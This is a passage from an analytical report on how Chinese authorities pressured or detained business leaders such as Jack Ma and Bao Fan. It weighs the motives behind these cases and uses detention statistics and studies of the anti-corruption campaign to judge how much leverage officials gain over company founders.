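Ma holds no executive post at Alibaba but has kept some formal power there. According to National Business Daily (2026), the company's 2026 annual report lists him as one of five members of the committee that leads the Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior figures entitled to nominate most of the board. In June 2026 he was photographed planting rice outside Hangzhou with Alibaba's chief executive, its chief scientist and Ant's chairman. Shen's *Hard work and endurance* (2026) presented the outing as a sign of resilience while Alibaba expanded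 in AI, though Alibaba owns Shen's newspaper. DIGITIMES's *Jack Ma's rice-field message and Alibaba's new AI confidence* (2026) also interpreted it as a message about AI. That August, a single source quoted in Yicai Global's *Jack Ma Invests USD76 Million to Raise Stake in Alibaba, Source Says* said Ma had spent more than HK$600 million on Alibaba shares in two days.

### Did Ma's speech or Ant's lending cause the crackdown?

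Many Western reports treated the halted listing as revenge for the speech. Some specialists in Chinese regulation think Ant's lending business was a bigger reason. Ant found and assessed borrowers but supplied only 1 to 2 per cent of the 1.8 trillion yuan lent through its platform. Banks supplied nearly all the rest and bore the losses if borrowers defaulted, so Ant had a reason to approve risky loans.

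Caixin Global's *What Blew Up the Ant Group IPO?* (2020) reported that the draft rules of 2 November would have required online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of any joint loan, which for Ant meant 540 billion yuan. Ant also had 170 billion yuan of loans packaged and sold as securities. Sun Haibo, a researcher cited by Caixin, estimated that Ant would have to raise its capital from about 35 billion yuan to 140 billion. Since online lending produced about half of Ant's profit, people buying its shares on 5 November would have relied on a prospectus already out of date. Wei Jingmiao, a professor of financial law quoted in KrASIA's *Ant's IPO has to wait for the small loan regulation*, called the draft rules the direct reason for the suspension.

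The legal scholar Angela Zhang makes this argument most fully in *Agility Over Stability* (2022), which shows that the central bank was drafting tougher rules for firms like Ant in 2018 and issued more in the summer of 2020. Its officials had reason to worry because Ezubao, an online platform for lending between individuals, had turned out to be a fraud that cost about 900,000 people almost 50 billion yuan, and protests broke out in 34 cities. Zhang argues that Ma saw new rules coming and gave his speech as a last attempt to stop them.

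But the central bank's worries do not explain why the regulators acted when they did. The Economist's *Regulators spoil Ant's party less than 48 hours before it starts trading* pointed out that the regulators had known about the listing and could have stepped in much earlier, and said a grudge against Ma was possible. The securities regulator had rushed Ant's application through, and in May 2020 government policy was still lenient toward internet platforms. Zhang herself calls the speech the deciding event.

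A third explanation concerns Ant's shareholders. According to The Standard's *Princeling ties blamed for halt to Ants IPO*, a summary of another Wall Street Journal report, Ant's complicated ownership was one of the main reasons for the halt to its IPO, and its investors included a grandson of the former president Jiang Zemin. If so, the halt was partly the result of a struggle within the elite, and Ma was not the only target.

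Zhang's evidence makes it likely that Ant would have faced much stricter rules even if Ma had said nothing, though it might have listed first. The speech seems to have helped the central bank overcome resistance from other parts of the government and made Ma a target as well as Ant.

### What the state gained

Ant's restructuring was the largest gain, and ordinary regulation explains most of it. In December 2020 regulators told Ant to separate payments from lending, hold more capital and reorganise as a financial holding company. Ma was out of public view at the time and had strong reason to want the regulators satisfied. Yet Zhang reports that Ant appeared slow to comply, and in April 2021 regulators summoned it again, along with 12 other financial technology firms, to give more specific instructions. So even with its controller under heavy pressure, Ant did not change until officials gave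 it detailed instructions and followed up on them. Regulators also made demands of the 12 other firms, whose founders were under no known pressure.

The antitrust fine looks similar. JD.com had complained about Alibaba's treatment of merchants in 2015, so the alleged offence predated Ma's speech. But officials moved unusually fast, finishing the investigation in four months when it could have taken years. Six months later they fined the food-delivery company Meituan 3 per cent of its domestic sales for similar conduct, compared with 4 per cent for Alibaba. The difference suggests that Ma's speech increased Alibaba's fine modestly, if at all.

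Ma's loss of voting control over Ant is harder to classify. Regulators have ordinary reasons to care who controls a financial company, and the change came 26 months after the summons, as part of Ant's application for a licence. But a founder with better relations in Beijing might have kept control, and the pressure on Ma probably made him more willing to give it up.

Of the authorities' gains, Ma's silence resulted most from personal pressure, because no regulation required it. He had planned to retire from management, but his speech shows that he had not planned to stop talking publicly. Alibaba's public tone also changed. Within weeks of the halted listing, its chairman, Daniel Zhang, was praising government supervision, and The Standard's *Alibaba boss Daniel Zhang praises China* contrasted his remarks with Ma's.

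Alibaba also promised in September 2021 to spend 100 billion yuan, more than five times its antitrust fine, by 2025 on "common prosperity", Xi's campaign to reduce inequality. But Tencent pledged the same amount that year while its founder, Pony Ma, remained chairman and chief executive. The campaign and the wider crackdown are enough to explain both pledges.

Ant has stayed obedient since. In October 2025 it was preparing to apply for a licence in Hong Kong to issue a stablecoin, a digital token tied to an ordinary currency, when Beijing told it to stop. Shi writes that work ended within days. JD.com reportedly dropped similar plans after similar instructions, though officials had never treated its founder as they treated Ma. Once a company depends on regulators for its licences, they may be able to secure its compliance with a directive alone, without acting against its founder.

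### Critics in prison

Two other outspoken businessmen fared much worse than Ma. One was Ren Zhiqiang, a Party member and former head of a state-owned property group. In early 2020 he wrote an essay that criticised the handling of the pandemic and appeared to describe Xi as a clown who still wanted to be emperor. On 22 September 2020 a Beijing court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for embezzlement, bribery and abuse of power. Ma gave his speech 32 days later, so he knew how severely critics could be punished.

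Sun Dawu ran a large private farming company in Hebei province. He had publicised an outbreak of swine fever that local officials were slow to acknowledge, and had supported human rights lawyers. His company was also in a land dispute with a state farm. Police detained him in November 2020 along with relatives and managers. In July 2021 a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for offences that included illegal fundraising and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague public-order charge that the authorities often use against critics.

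We can learn little about leverage from either man's conviction. Ren had retired and no longer ran a company. In Sun's case the authorities removed almost the whole leadership of his company, which is closer to what Schelling called brute force than to coercion. Both sentences may have frightened other critics. Both courts convicted on charges other than speech, so it is difficult to say how much of the punishment was for what the men had said.

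Ma may have been treated more mildly because he had criticised regulators and banks but had quoted Xi with respect. Another possible reason is that Alibaba and Ant were important to the economy and had many foreign investors, whom an arrest would have alarmed. Or investigators may have had no criminal case against him. Three men are too few to compare to tell which explanation is right.

### Founders who stepped back

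Other founders gave up posts during the crackdown without any known summons or threat to them personally.

| Founder | Company | What he gave up | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin Huang | Pinduoduo (e-commerce) | Chief executive in July 2020; chairman and extra voting rights in March 2021 | Research in food and life sciences |
| Zhang Yiming | ByteDance (owner of TikTok) | Chief executive and chairman during 2021 | Long-term strategy; he said he lacked some skills of a good manager |
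| Su Hua | Kuaishou (short videos) | Chief executive in October 2021; stayed as chairman | Long-term strategy |
| Richard Liu | JD.com (e-commerce) | Chief executive in April 2022; stayed as chairman and kept most of the votes | Long-term strategy and rural development |

Three of these departures as chief executive, and Huang's as chairman, came within about 13 months. The founders were young to step down, with Huang aged 41 and Zhang 38. Chen links such resignations, and the large charitable gifts that many founders made at the time, to a wish to fall in line with common prosperity. Founders who had watched Ma might well have decided that a lower profile was safer.

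There is also evidence that some founders had already planned to step back. Huang stepped down as chief executive three months before Ma's speech, and Liu had left posts at dozens of JD.com's subsidiaries before the crackdown began. The founders of Tencent, Baidu, Meituan and Xiaomi all stayed on, so there was probably no general instruction to leave. Most likely, several founders already wanted to do less, and the crackdown led them to step back sooner. The strongest sign of fear is that Huang gave up his extra votes, since he could have kept them and still taken up research. Liu kept his, which suggests that he wanted less attention but did not expect the state to take his company.

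If fear contributed to these resignations, it did not obviously help the state. Nobody is known to have ordered these men to resign, and by 2023 officials were trying to persuade entrepreneurs to invest and be active again.

### How far one case can go

Ma's case shows that officials can sideline even a founder as rich and famous as he was. They can do so without an arrest, a charge or any published order against him, which makes the threat easy for them to use.

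Ma's case is weaker evidence that obedience brings relief. He went quiet at once, but regulators fined Ant six months after he gave up control, and another year and a half passed before Xi shook his hand. By then the economy was weak and the government wanted private companies to invest in AI, so his rehabilitation may have owed more to the state's needs than to his good behaviour. Another founder could not have told from this which of Ma's concessions had helped, if any.

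Ma also did not leave China for good, which the model in the previous section predicts a founder would do if he feared arbitrary punishment enough. He lived abroad for long periods but returned, and by 2026 he was reportedly buying more Alibaba shares. But most of his fortune was in Chinese companies, which made leaving unusually expensive for him. It would be less expensive for a founder with a small team and a product that can run from Singapore.

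The biggest limitation of this case is that none of the known demands on Ma or his companies depended on an honest account of something only engineers inside the firm could observe. Officials could check whether Ant had cancelled its listing, raised its capital and changed its voting structure, and anyone could notice that Ma had stopped giving speeches. The case is therefore not evidence of whether a frightened founder would give an honest account when outsiders could not check it.

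## The case of Bao Fan and other detained financiers

Jack Ma lost much of his influence without any known arrest. Bao Fan, an investment banker who had persuaded Ma to invest in his firm, disappeared in February 2023. The authorities held him for almost thirty months and never announced why they took him or why they let him go.

### A banker to the internet companies

Bao worked at Morgan Stanley and Credit Suisse before he and two partners founded China Renaissance in 2005. The firm advised young technology companies on raising money, merging and going public. Bao made his name by brokering mergers between rivals. According to *High-profile Chinese dealmaker Bao Fan released from detention after two years*, a Reuters report published by DealStreetAsia, these joined the ride-hailing firms Didi and Kuaidi, the food-delivery companies Meituan and Dianping, and the travel platforms Ctrip and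 Qunar.

China Renaissance listed its shares in Hong Kong in 2018. Its private equity funds, which pooled outside investors' money to buy stakes in companies, managed more than $8.8 billion at the end of 2020, and Bao's stake in the firm was worth over $800 million at its peak, according to Fortune's *One of China’s most famous bankers loses $750 million in wealth* (2024). Bao knew founders, investors and bankers across the industry, so investigators could have wanted information from him as well as to examine any conduct of his own.

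### Disappearance and release

On 16 February 2023 China Renaissance announced that it could not contact Bao, its chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder. The board added that it knew of nothing connecting his absence to the firm's business (China Renaissance, *Inside Information*, 2023). The next day the shares fell by as much as half before closing down 28 per cent (Shen, *China Renaissance Shares Tank After Investment Bank’s Chairman Bao Fan Goes Missing*, 2023).

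Ten days later, in a second notice also titled *Inside Information* (2023), the company said it had learned that Bao was "cooperating in an investigation" by "certain authorities" on the mainland. It did not name them or say whether he was a witness or a suspect. In May a Chinese financial publication reported that disciplinary and supervision officials were holding him, which suggests liuzhi. On 9 August, China Renaissance's *Voluntary Announcement* (2023) confirmed that he was still cooperating. By then he had been missing for almost six months, and the legal limit for liuzhi at the time was six months. Officials may have moved him into the ordinary criminal process after that, but nobody has published the legal basis for the remaining two years.

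China Renaissance missed the 31 March 2023 deadline for its 2022 results, which Hong Kong's listing rules required it to agree with its auditors before publishing them. The company announced the delay and a halt in trading, which lasted 17 months (China Renaissance, 2023). Its auditor, Deloitte, resigned in December 2023, according to *China Renaissance CEO Fan Bao & COO Yang Chen*, a timeline of the case by the trade site Caproasia.

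Bao gave up all his posts on 2 February 2024, "for health reasons and to spend more time on his family affairs". His co-founder Xie Yi Jing replaced him. Outsiders could not tell whether Bao had decided freely or where he was at the time.

When trading resumed on 9 September 2024, the shares fell by 66 per cent according to Fortune and 72 per cent according to Reuters, perhaps because one figure is for the close and the other for the day's low. A month later Bao's wife, Hui Yin Ching, became chair. Caproasia puts her holding at 48.71 per cent, close to the nearly 49 per cent that Reuters attributes to Bao, so the family appears to have kept its shares.

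In February 2025 there were reports that Bao might face bribery charges. On 8 August, Caixin's *China Renaissance Founder No Longer Under Investigation, Sources Say* (2025) first reported that the inquiry into him was over. Bao's lawyer declined to comment, and the company said only that he no longer took part in its daily management. In AFP's *Chinese tech financier released after probe* (2025), an anonymous former colleague confirmed that he had been released.

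### What his absence cost the firm

China Renaissance's revenue fell by 37 per cent to about 1 billion yuan in 2023, and its staff shrank by a quarter, according to its *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2023*. But share listings and private fundraising were slumping across the market, and the firm's loss of 472 million yuan in 2023 followed a loss of 430 million in 2022, when Bao was in charge all year.

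The company blamed Bao's situation for having to stop raising money for two new funds, which then made no further investments. One of the funds still owed the company about 881 million yuan for investments it had taken over from the company in 2022. In March 2024 the company agreed to take back investments valued at 791 million yuan and to give up the remaining 90 million it was owed.

Fees from advising on deals, the part of the business that relied most on contacts like Bao's, fell by 66 per cent, while transaction and advisory fees at the group's separately run mainland brokerage fell by 23 per cent. The two businesses have different clients, so the gap is only weak evidence that Bao's absence mattered.

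The firm survived partly because an executive committee could run it from the first day. It also had plenty of cash, and repaid all 2.1 billion yuan of its bank loans during 2023. It returned to profit in 2025, earning 101 million yuan. According to China Renaissance's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*, AI and robotics companies accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the value of the private financing it arranged that year. Caproasia reported talks in October 2025 to raise $600 million for a venture investing in BNB, a digital token linked to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

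China Renaissance's share price had partly recovered before Bao's release became public. It was about HK$10 before he disappeared, about HK$2.45 after the first day of renewed trading, and HK$6.87 on 8 August 2025, just before Caixin's report. One likely reason is that a China Renaissance fund had invested in Circle, an American stablecoin issuer whose shares soared when they listed in June 2025. But China Renaissance's shares also rose 17 per cent on 8 August, so some traders may have heard about the release early.

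Investigators made one publicly known demand on China Renaissance, which received a notification in the last quarter of 2023 and paid about 77.7 million yuan ($11 million) in connection with Bao's case. Citing legal advice, the company said that authorities can require such a payment if they think the money may be linked to a case, and that a court would have to decide whether the money was unlawful. The new auditor could not establish whether the company would get the money back. By August 2026, the company had reassessed the payment and restated some earlier accounts, according to its *Unaudited Interim Results for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

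The payment was less than 5 per cent of the firm's cash and similar holdings, so officials probably did not detain Bao mainly to raise money. The payment is also a poor test of leverage, because the company could hardly refuse and officials could immediately see whether the money had arrived.

### The plan to move money to Singapore

Shortly after Bao disappeared, the Financial Times reported that he had been preparing to move part of his fortune from mainland China and Hong Kong to Singapore. According to the article, which Today in the Markets reposted, he was setting up a family office (a private company that manages one family's wealth) there in late 2022.

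The newspaper cited four unnamed people with knowledge of Bao's plans. The Guardian Nigeria's *Chinese banker ‘was looking to move wealth to Singapore before disappearance’* (2023) and *China's rich flee crackdowns for 'Asia's Switzerland' Singapore* repeat the claim from the same four people, so the many versions all rest on one piece of reporting. Having four sources makes the claim more credible, and the plan is plausible because many wealthy Chinese were opening family offices in Singapore at the time. But no company registration, bank record or statement from Bao has come to light to confirm it.

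Even if the report is right, it does not show that the plan caused the detention. A family office is legal, and Bao's main asset was a company incorporated in the Cayman Islands and listed in Hong Kong, so he could have moved some of his wealth without breaking mainland limits on taking money abroad. He may have begun planning because investigators were already getting close to him. They may also have acted sooner because they feared he would leave, but nobody has reported evidence of that.

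### Witness, suspect or warning

The best-supported explanation for Bao's detention, which Reuters attributed to its sources, is that investigators wanted his help with a case against a former colleague. A machine-written summary beside an article on Caixin's website identifies the colleague as Cong Lin, a former executive at the state-owned bank ICBC, who joined China Renaissance as president in 2020 and came under investigation in the summer of 2022. The summary also mentions a signing bonus of 20 million yuan, but it gets the date of Bao's release wrong by more than a year, so the bonus in particular needs better evidence.

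A witness would not normally need to be away for thirty months. The reports of possible bribery charges suggest that Bao was a suspect from the start or became one later. If investigators thought he had hired Cong as a reward for past favours at the bank, the same facts would have made him both a witness against Cong and a suspect himself, and the phrase "cooperating in an investigation" could describe either role.

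Whatever his legal status, Bao lost his liberty and his posts, and by September 2024 his fortune was down 93 per cent from its peak. No court is publicly known to have found him guilty, and it is unclear whether investigators dropped the case for lack of evidence, decided that he had helped enough or responded to a change in policy. His release came six months after Xi's meeting with private business leaders. Christopher Beddor, an analyst quoted by Reuters, called it a positive signal but expected the anti-corruption campaign in finance to continue.

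Officials may also have wanted to frighten other financiers. Bao disappeared during a wide campaign against corruption and high living in finance, and people noticed because he was famous. But according to Schelling, a warning works best if people know what to avoid. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted by Fortune, said the lack of transparency about why financiers were being detained would not help bring capital back to China.

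Founders therefore drew different lessons depending on which explanation they believed. Those who accepted the bribery story could stop paying officials and be careful about hiring former state bankers, while those who thought Bao had just known the wrong person would see a greater risk of arbitrary detention and might be more likely to leave.

Some of this fear was older than Bao's case. Euromoney's *China*, a column about his disappearance, describes an earlier conversation with students who wanted to work in New York because money made in China "can always be taken away from you".

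### Four other detentions

Four other business leaders disappeared into custody or official questioning between 2015 and 2020, with very different results. Two of them, Duan Weihong and Jin Baofang, were not financiers, but their cases help show this range.

| Person and business | Time held or out of contact | What became public | What happened to the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao Fan, China Renaissance | Almost 30 months, 2023 to 2025 | Company notices of an investigation; no official reason | Shrank, then returned to profit |
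| Xiao Jianhua, Tomorrow Holding (finance) | Held from January 2017; sentenced to 13 years in 2022 | Almost nothing official for years, then charges and a verdict | Regulators took it apart |
| Duan Weihong, property developer | Held from September 2017; reappeared in 2023 | No official account; her former husband's memoir | Little reliable information |
| Guo Guangchang, Fosun (conglomerate) | A few days in December 2015 | Company notice that he was assisting an investigation | One-day trading halt, then business as usual |
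| Jin Baofang, JA Solar (solar panels) | Detained in November 2020; back at work in 2021 | Company notice that he was in liuzhi; no alleged offence | Kept growing |

Xiao Jianhua managed investments for some of China's most powerful families. Men took him from a hotel in Hong Kong, where mainland police had no power to make arrests. A newspaper advertisement in his name soon claimed that he was receiving medical treatment abroad. In 2019 regulators took over Baoshang Bank, which had lent his group about 156 billion yuan that the group did not repay, and in 2020 they seized nine more financial companies linked to him. In August 2022 a Shanghai court convicted him of bribery, illegally taking deposits and misusing clients' money, and fined his group 55 billion yuan.

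The authorities apparently wanted to punish Xiao and dismantle a group they considered a danger to the financial system. In Schelling's terms, this was closer to brute force than to coercion, though the authorities may also have needed Xiao's help to find the assets. The court said it had been lenient because he admitted guilt and helped recover money. Xiao's is the only one of the five cases in which the authorities officially stated what a detainee gave in return for milder treatment.

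Investigators probably wanted Duan Weihong for what she knew about politicians. She had been close to the family of the former premier Wen Jiabao, and she disappeared in Beijing weeks after the Party removed Sun Zhengcai, a senior leader she also knew. Most of what the public knows comes from her former husband, Desmond Shum, whose memoir *Red Roulette* appeared in 2021. Shum said Duan called him just before publication, after four years of silence, and asked him to stop the book. He published it anyway. Officials seem to have used Duan to put pressure on someone beyond their reach, as with Ma's call to his friend in France, which also failed.

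Guo Guangchang's absence looks most like the questioning of a witness. Inquirer's *China Renaissance shares plunge after investment bank says chairman unreachable* (2023) lists him among at least five executives who became unreachable in 2015. Fosun said he was assisting judicial authorities, and he appeared at a company meeting in Shanghai four days after he was first reported missing. Earlier that year, a Shanghai court had found that the former head of a state-owned food company bought villas from Fosun at a discount. Fosun denied wrongdoing, and neither it nor the authorities said whether the case was connected to his absence.

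Officials' aim in detaining Jin Baofang is the hardest to identify. JA Solar told investors that a supervisory commission in Pingdu, a city in Shandong province, had opened a case against him and placed him in liuzhi. The use of liuzhi suggests a corruption inquiry, but he could have been suspected of giving bribes or held mainly to provide evidence against an official. He later returned to running the company, so officials probably did not set out to remove him. JA Solar's revenue rose by more than half in 2021, when demand for solar panels was booming.

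### What other business leaders could learn

How much a detention hurt a firm depended on its length and on the kind of business. Guo's absence from Fosun was too short to disrupt it much. JA Solar had factories, orders and managers who could carry on for months without Jin. China Renaissance sold advice and depended on trust, and investors in its new funds had been relying on Bao in particular. An AI lab probably falls between these last two, because its models and computers keep working without the founder but its research direction and fundraising may suffer.

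Xiao's group did not survive, but breaking it up appears to have been one of the state's aims, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens to a firm when its founder goes missing. In the other cases, there is no sign that officials wanted to destroy the firm. That should reassure shareholders more than founders, who can lose years of their lives while their companies recover.

Nobody could have predicted the outcomes from the first announcements. Fosun and China Renaissance both said, in almost the same words, that their chairman was helping with an investigation, yet Guo was back within days and Bao was away for two and a half years. As Fortune (2023) noted soon after Bao disappeared, some missing executives return to work and others go to prison. When a company says its chairman is "cooperating", rival founders, lenders and employees therefore cannot tell how serious the matter is. Even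 China Renaissance wrote in September 2024 that it had "no reliable information" about the inquiry, although Bao was still its controlling shareholder.

Most of the official-sounding information came from companies, because stock exchanges required them to tell investors when a chairman was absent. JA Solar, listed in Shenzhen, gave the clearest notice of the five, naming both the measure and the authority. Duan's business was private and published nothing comparable. Under these rules, companies report that someone has gone, and sometimes that they have returned, but disclose little about what the person did wrong or agreed to.

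Other founders most need to know whether detainees who cooperated were released sooner, and these cases don't show that. Jin and Guo may have cooperated fully, or they may have had little to tell. Bao may have refused to cooperate for two years, or he may have cooperated from the first day and waited for the case against Cong to finish. Given this uncertainty, a sensible founder would prepare for any outcome by appointing a deputy, keeping cash in the firm and perhaps moving family or money abroad before trouble starts. If the Singapore report is accurate, a founder might conclude that Bao began preparing too late.

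### The cases nobody hears about

These five are not a representative sample. Four of them controlled listed companies or large financial groups, and Duan became known abroad because her former husband wrote a book in English. The owner of an unlisted factory in a small city can spend months in custody without any announcement or press report. Foreign journalists also pay more attention to companies with foreign shareholders, who have a reason to ask questions.

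It is hard to say which way relying on publicized cases distorts estimates of the harm. Large listed companies have deputies, cash and access to lawyers, so smaller firms probably suffer more when their owners disappear. On the other hand, an owner whom investigators question for two days and send home may never make the news, so the typical detention would look longer than it is. Political connections also make a case more newsworthy, so the famous cases may overstate how often detentions are about politics.

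The missing cases that matter most to the question of leverage are those in which an official threatened a founder, who gave way at once. Both sides would have good reason to keep quiet. A study of known detentions would therefore miss many of the threats that worked, and would count mainly people who were detained because a threat was not enough or for reasons other than leverage.

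## How many business leaders are detained, and for what reasons

The CCDI publishes the number of people placed in liuzhi each year but does not say how many of them run private companies. Listed companies publish a notice when a chairman goes missing, but most Chinese firms are not listed. Together, these sources give a rough idea of how common detention is, but they are less useful for understanding motive. Economists have studied motive by comparing companies whose executives were investigated with similar companies whose executives were not.

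### Who is in liuzhi

The supervisory commissions placed 47,000 people in liuzhi in 2025, according to Yang's *China's anti-graft authorities reveal extent of year's work* (2026). That was up from 38,000 in 2024, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *China Monitor #3* (2026), and about 80 per cent more than the 26,000 in 2023 reported in official data cited by Safeguard Defenders. The total since 2018 is much less certain. Safeguard Defenders estimated 92,300 to 184,600 cases from March 2018 to September 2024, while Radio Free Asia's *EXPLAINED* (2025) gives about 200,000 people since 2018.

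Most of these people are probably officials or managers of public bodies, because the Supervision Law applies mainly to them. It applies to private business people mainly when they are suspected of giving bribes, and the authorities publish separate figures for that group.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People placed in liuzhi | 38,000 | 47,000 |
| Suspected bribe-givers under investigation | 26,000 | 33,000 |
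| Bribe-givers sent to prosecutors | 4,271 | 4,306 |
| People charged with giving bribes | 3,068 | 2,982 (January to November) |

The second and third rows come from *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed*. The last row combines Arnold & Porter's *China Anti-Corruption* (2026) with a chart by the law firm Global Law Office (2025) that starts at 2,306 people in 2020.

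Private people probably made up less than half of those in liuzhi in 2025. For them to make up half, the commissions would have had to detain about 23,500 of the 33,000 suspected bribe-givers, or 71 per cent, but they sent only 13 per cent to prosecutors. Founders must be a minority of the bribe-givers, who also include sales staff, middlemen and officials who paid for a promotion.

The number of prosecutions would be a poor guide to how many founders are detained. Global Law Office explains that a commission can question a company's executives as witnesses or place them in liuzhi, and can later pass a bribery case to an ordinary regulator for an administrative penalty. Xinhua's *China steps up judicial efforts to fight corruption* (2026) reports that prosecutors accepted cases against 30,500 people for crimes connected with public office in 2025. Some people detained late that year will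 have reached prosecutors in 2026, but even the 2024 detention figure, 38,000, is higher than the number of people prosecutors received in 2025. Thousands of people a year therefore seem to leave liuzhi without facing charges. Some may have broken only Party rules, and others may have been witnesses, as Guo Guangchang of Fosun appears to have been when officials questioned him in 2015.

### What listed companies disclose

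Anti-corruption investigators detained the chairman or controlling owner of at least 17 companies listed on the mainland exchanges in 2024 up to 13 June, according to Caixin's *China Anti-Graft Investigators Detain Top Leaders of 17 Listed Firms This Year* (2024). Several had already been released by then. The Economist counted 39 detained executives in 2025 by early October, more than half of them held far from their companies' headquarters. In November 2026, Financial Street Securities announced that its chairman had been detained, according to The Star's *China brokerage Financial Street Securities says chairman detained and under investigation* (2026).

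The two counts cannot be compared to show a trend, because Caixin counted companies that had lost a chairman or controlling owner in just over five months, while The Economist counted executives over about nine. The Economist's later figure allows a rough estimate of risk. The China Association for Public Companies (2026) counted 5,519 companies listed on the mainland in April 2026. If each of the 39 executives came from a different listed company, investigators had detained someone at about 0.7 per cent of these firms, or close to 1 per cent over a full year. If that risk stayed the same for ten years, a company would have about a 9 per cent chance of losing at least one executive in this way.

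This estimate covers private companies, which make up 63 per cent of the total, and state-controlled companies, which make up 27 per cent, so the risk to a private founder could be higher or lower than the estimate.

Kumar's *In Xi's China tycoons are vanishing, and Liuzhi may be the reason* points out that most affected companies are unlisted, so company notices also leave them out. Even listed companies may not announce an exit ban, since the founder can still go to the office and there is no absence to report.

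Most company notices about detentions, like China Renaissance's about Bao Fan, include little about the cause. In June 2024, for example, Shanghai Xuerong Biotechnology, a mushroom grower, announced briefly that investigators in Gansu, a poor north-western province, had detained its chairman, Yang Yongping.

### Whether investigators choose the guilty

Chinese authorities say that detention punishes crime. In the CCDI's annual work report in January 2026, its head, Li Xi, described bribe-givers as "hunting" officials and therefore as a source of corruption, and promised to pursue those who offend knowingly and repeatedly. He also promised to act against officials who use their power to shelter businesses, and against the spread of capital into politics, which is a political aim as well as a legal one.

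According to the official account, honest companies benefit because they no longer lose contracts to rivals who pay bribes. The authorities' actions offer some support for this. Arnold & Porter notes that in July 2025 the Ministry of Public Security publicised five cases of corruption inside companies and encouraged private firms to tighten their controls. The company may well be the victim in such cases.

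*Is the Chinese Anticorruption Campaign Authentic?* (Griffin, Liu and Shu, 2022), a study of listed companies, is the best test of the official account. It examines whether executives under investigation came from firms that already looked corrupt, whether political ties affected who was investigated, and whether firms behaved better afterwards.

No official list existed, so the researchers compiled their own data. According to an online appendix from 2021, they began with managers' biographies, the CCDI's published cases, company announcements and newspaper articles. They searched the announcements and articles for 34 phrases, including "taken away", "unable to contact" and "escape abroad", and read the 5,866 announcements and 8,102 articles that contained at least one. They found 408 investigations at 386 companies between December 2012 and June 2019. Twenty-two companies appear twice because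 their investigations were at least three years apart.

They then matched each company with one that had no investigation, was in the same industry, and had the same type of control, state or private. The match's market value had to be between half and one and a half times that of the original company. Among the candidates, they chose the one whose ratio of accounting value to market value was closest to the original company's. They compared the pairs on twelve signs of possible corruption in the year before the investigation, such as loans to businesses connected with the owner, breaches of regulations, and the share of posts about the company on an investors' forum that mentioned corruption.

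Executives under investigation tended to come from companies with weaker governance, more self-dealing and less efficient management. At private companies, earlier breaches of regulations predicted an investigation, as did sales that grew faster than profits and investment out of line with sales. At state-controlled companies, earlier breaches made no clear difference, and the better predictors included weak oversight by other large shareholders and a chief executive close to retirement. So private founders who followed the rules probably reduced their risk of investigation.

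Companies with ties to senior leaders who had fallen were also more likely to face an investigation, while companies whose executives had attended the same university as a current top leader were less likely to. *Is the Chinese Anti-Corruption Campaign Effective?* (2017), an earlier version that covered 150 companies up to 2015, found that the university effect came from Tsinghua and Peking, the two most prestigious universities in China. Investigators may have avoided executives who might know a leader, but Griffin and colleagues also allow that graduates of those two universities may have been less corrupt.

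In the earlier version, a company was also more likely to be investigated if one of its top executives had been a senior official, and this was clearest for former local officials. About a third of the corporate investigations seemed to be connected to the investigation of a politician. When the economists left those cases out, signs of corruption still predicted which companies were investigated, so elite politics explains only some of the cases.

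The campaign changed companies' behaviour much less than one might expect from the number of investigations. The published study found substantial drops only in chief executives' pay and reported spending on business entertainment. The earlier version compared 2011 with the average for 2013 to 2015. Entertainment spending fell by a fifth as a share of assets and two other measures improved, but loans to related businesses doubled and breaches of regulations rose by three-quarters. Griffin and colleagues found little improvement overall when they compared mainland companies with similar ones in Hong Kong, which had no such campaign. Companies whose own executives had come under investigation did not improve significantly on these measures either.

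This is some of the best evidence on whether fear changes conduct that officials find hard to check. Waiters, colleagues and other guests can see a banquet, and an auditor can find the bill, whereas a loan to the chairman's cousin is easier to disguise. A 2015 study by Qian and Wen, cited by Griffin and colleagues, found that the campaign cut imports of luxury goods by 55 per cent but had no effect on luxuries that people could enjoy out of public view. Both results fit the prediction that people obey where officials can see them. The fall in entertainment spending may overstate obedience, because a company can record a banquet as something else.

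The study is a limited guide to private founders today because it covers many managers of state-controlled companies and ends before regulators halted Ant's listing. Griffin and colleagues also left out a few executives whom investigators had cleared, and others whose alleged corruption was unrelated to the company. These exclusions make sense in a study of corporate corruption, but they remove some cases in which officials may have detained an innocent person.

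### Two estimates for the very rich

Newspapers often say that appearing on a list of China's richest people leads to prison. The best-known list comes from the Hurun Report, a Shanghai publisher. *Price of being billionaire in China*, by Rui, describes a study he wrote with Xianjie He and Tusheng Xiao. The study found that the authorities had investigated, arrested or charged 16.95 per cent of entrepreneurs after they appeared on the list, compared with 6.84 per cent of other entrepreneurs over the same period.

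Hurun's own figure is far lower. Hurun found 35 people in trouble over economic crimes, or 1.1 per cent of everyone it had listed since 1999 (Cole 2015, *Real Estate Tycoons Lead List of Prosecuted Chinese Billionaires*). Including another ten who had gone missing or fled abroad raises the figure to only about 1.4 per cent.

Most of the gap probably comes from whom each study counted. Rui and his co-authors started with the 50 richest people in each year from 1999 to 2007 and kept those who controlled a listed company, leaving 117 companies. Hurun's percentage implies a total of about 3,200 people, many of whom were less rich and had joined the list recently, so they had less time to get into trouble. Rui's percentage may also rest on only ten people, since ten out of 59 is 16.95 per cent and 59 of the companies in the sample were listed on the mainland.

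The two also counted different events. Rui's figure includes people who were only investigated, while Hurun counted people the authorities had charged, arrested or otherwise prosecuted for economic crimes. The broader definition would help explain why even Rui's comparison group has a rate six times Hurun's. Hurun also has a commercial interest in showing that its list is safe to appear on.

Rui thinks public resentment of the rich leads the government to look harder at people on the list. That may be true, but the richest owners also run larger businesses and deal with more officials, which would expose them to investigation even without a published ranking. Of Hurun's 35 cases, 11 were in property and nine in finance. Both industries depend heavily on official approval or bank loans, so neither estimate is much use for judging the risk to the founder of a software company.

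### Detention for money

In profit-driven enforcement, local authorities detain a founder to raise money, a motive that has little to do with guilt or national policy. Many local governments are short of cash after years of weak growth, and Kumar, drawing on The Economist, describes growing reports of the practice. A profitable company in another province is a convenient target because the local government does not depend on it for jobs or taxes, and its owner has no connections in the local police.

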